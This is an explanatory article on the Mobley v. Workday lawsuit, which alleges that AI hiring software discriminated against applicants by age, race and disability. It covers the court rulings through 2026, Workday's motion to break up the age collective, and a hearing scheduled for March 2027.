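A major American lawsuit over hiring software depends partly on who made the decision. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected each time, often within minutes. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, which would make it liable under discrimination law even though it wasn't hiring anyone.

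A rejection within minutes suggests that no person read the application. The rejection could have come from a trained model or from a fixed rule that the employer set, such as requiring a licence, because both work equally fast.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Sellers reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

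More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. It also says that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

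If the court accepts that argument, applicants may have to sue separately, and each would have to find out how one employer's software settings and recruiters affected one application. Few could afford that. But if employers used the features in very different ways, a single trial might give a misleading answer for many of them. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. According to Mills, it will hear the request to break up the age group on 9 March 2027.
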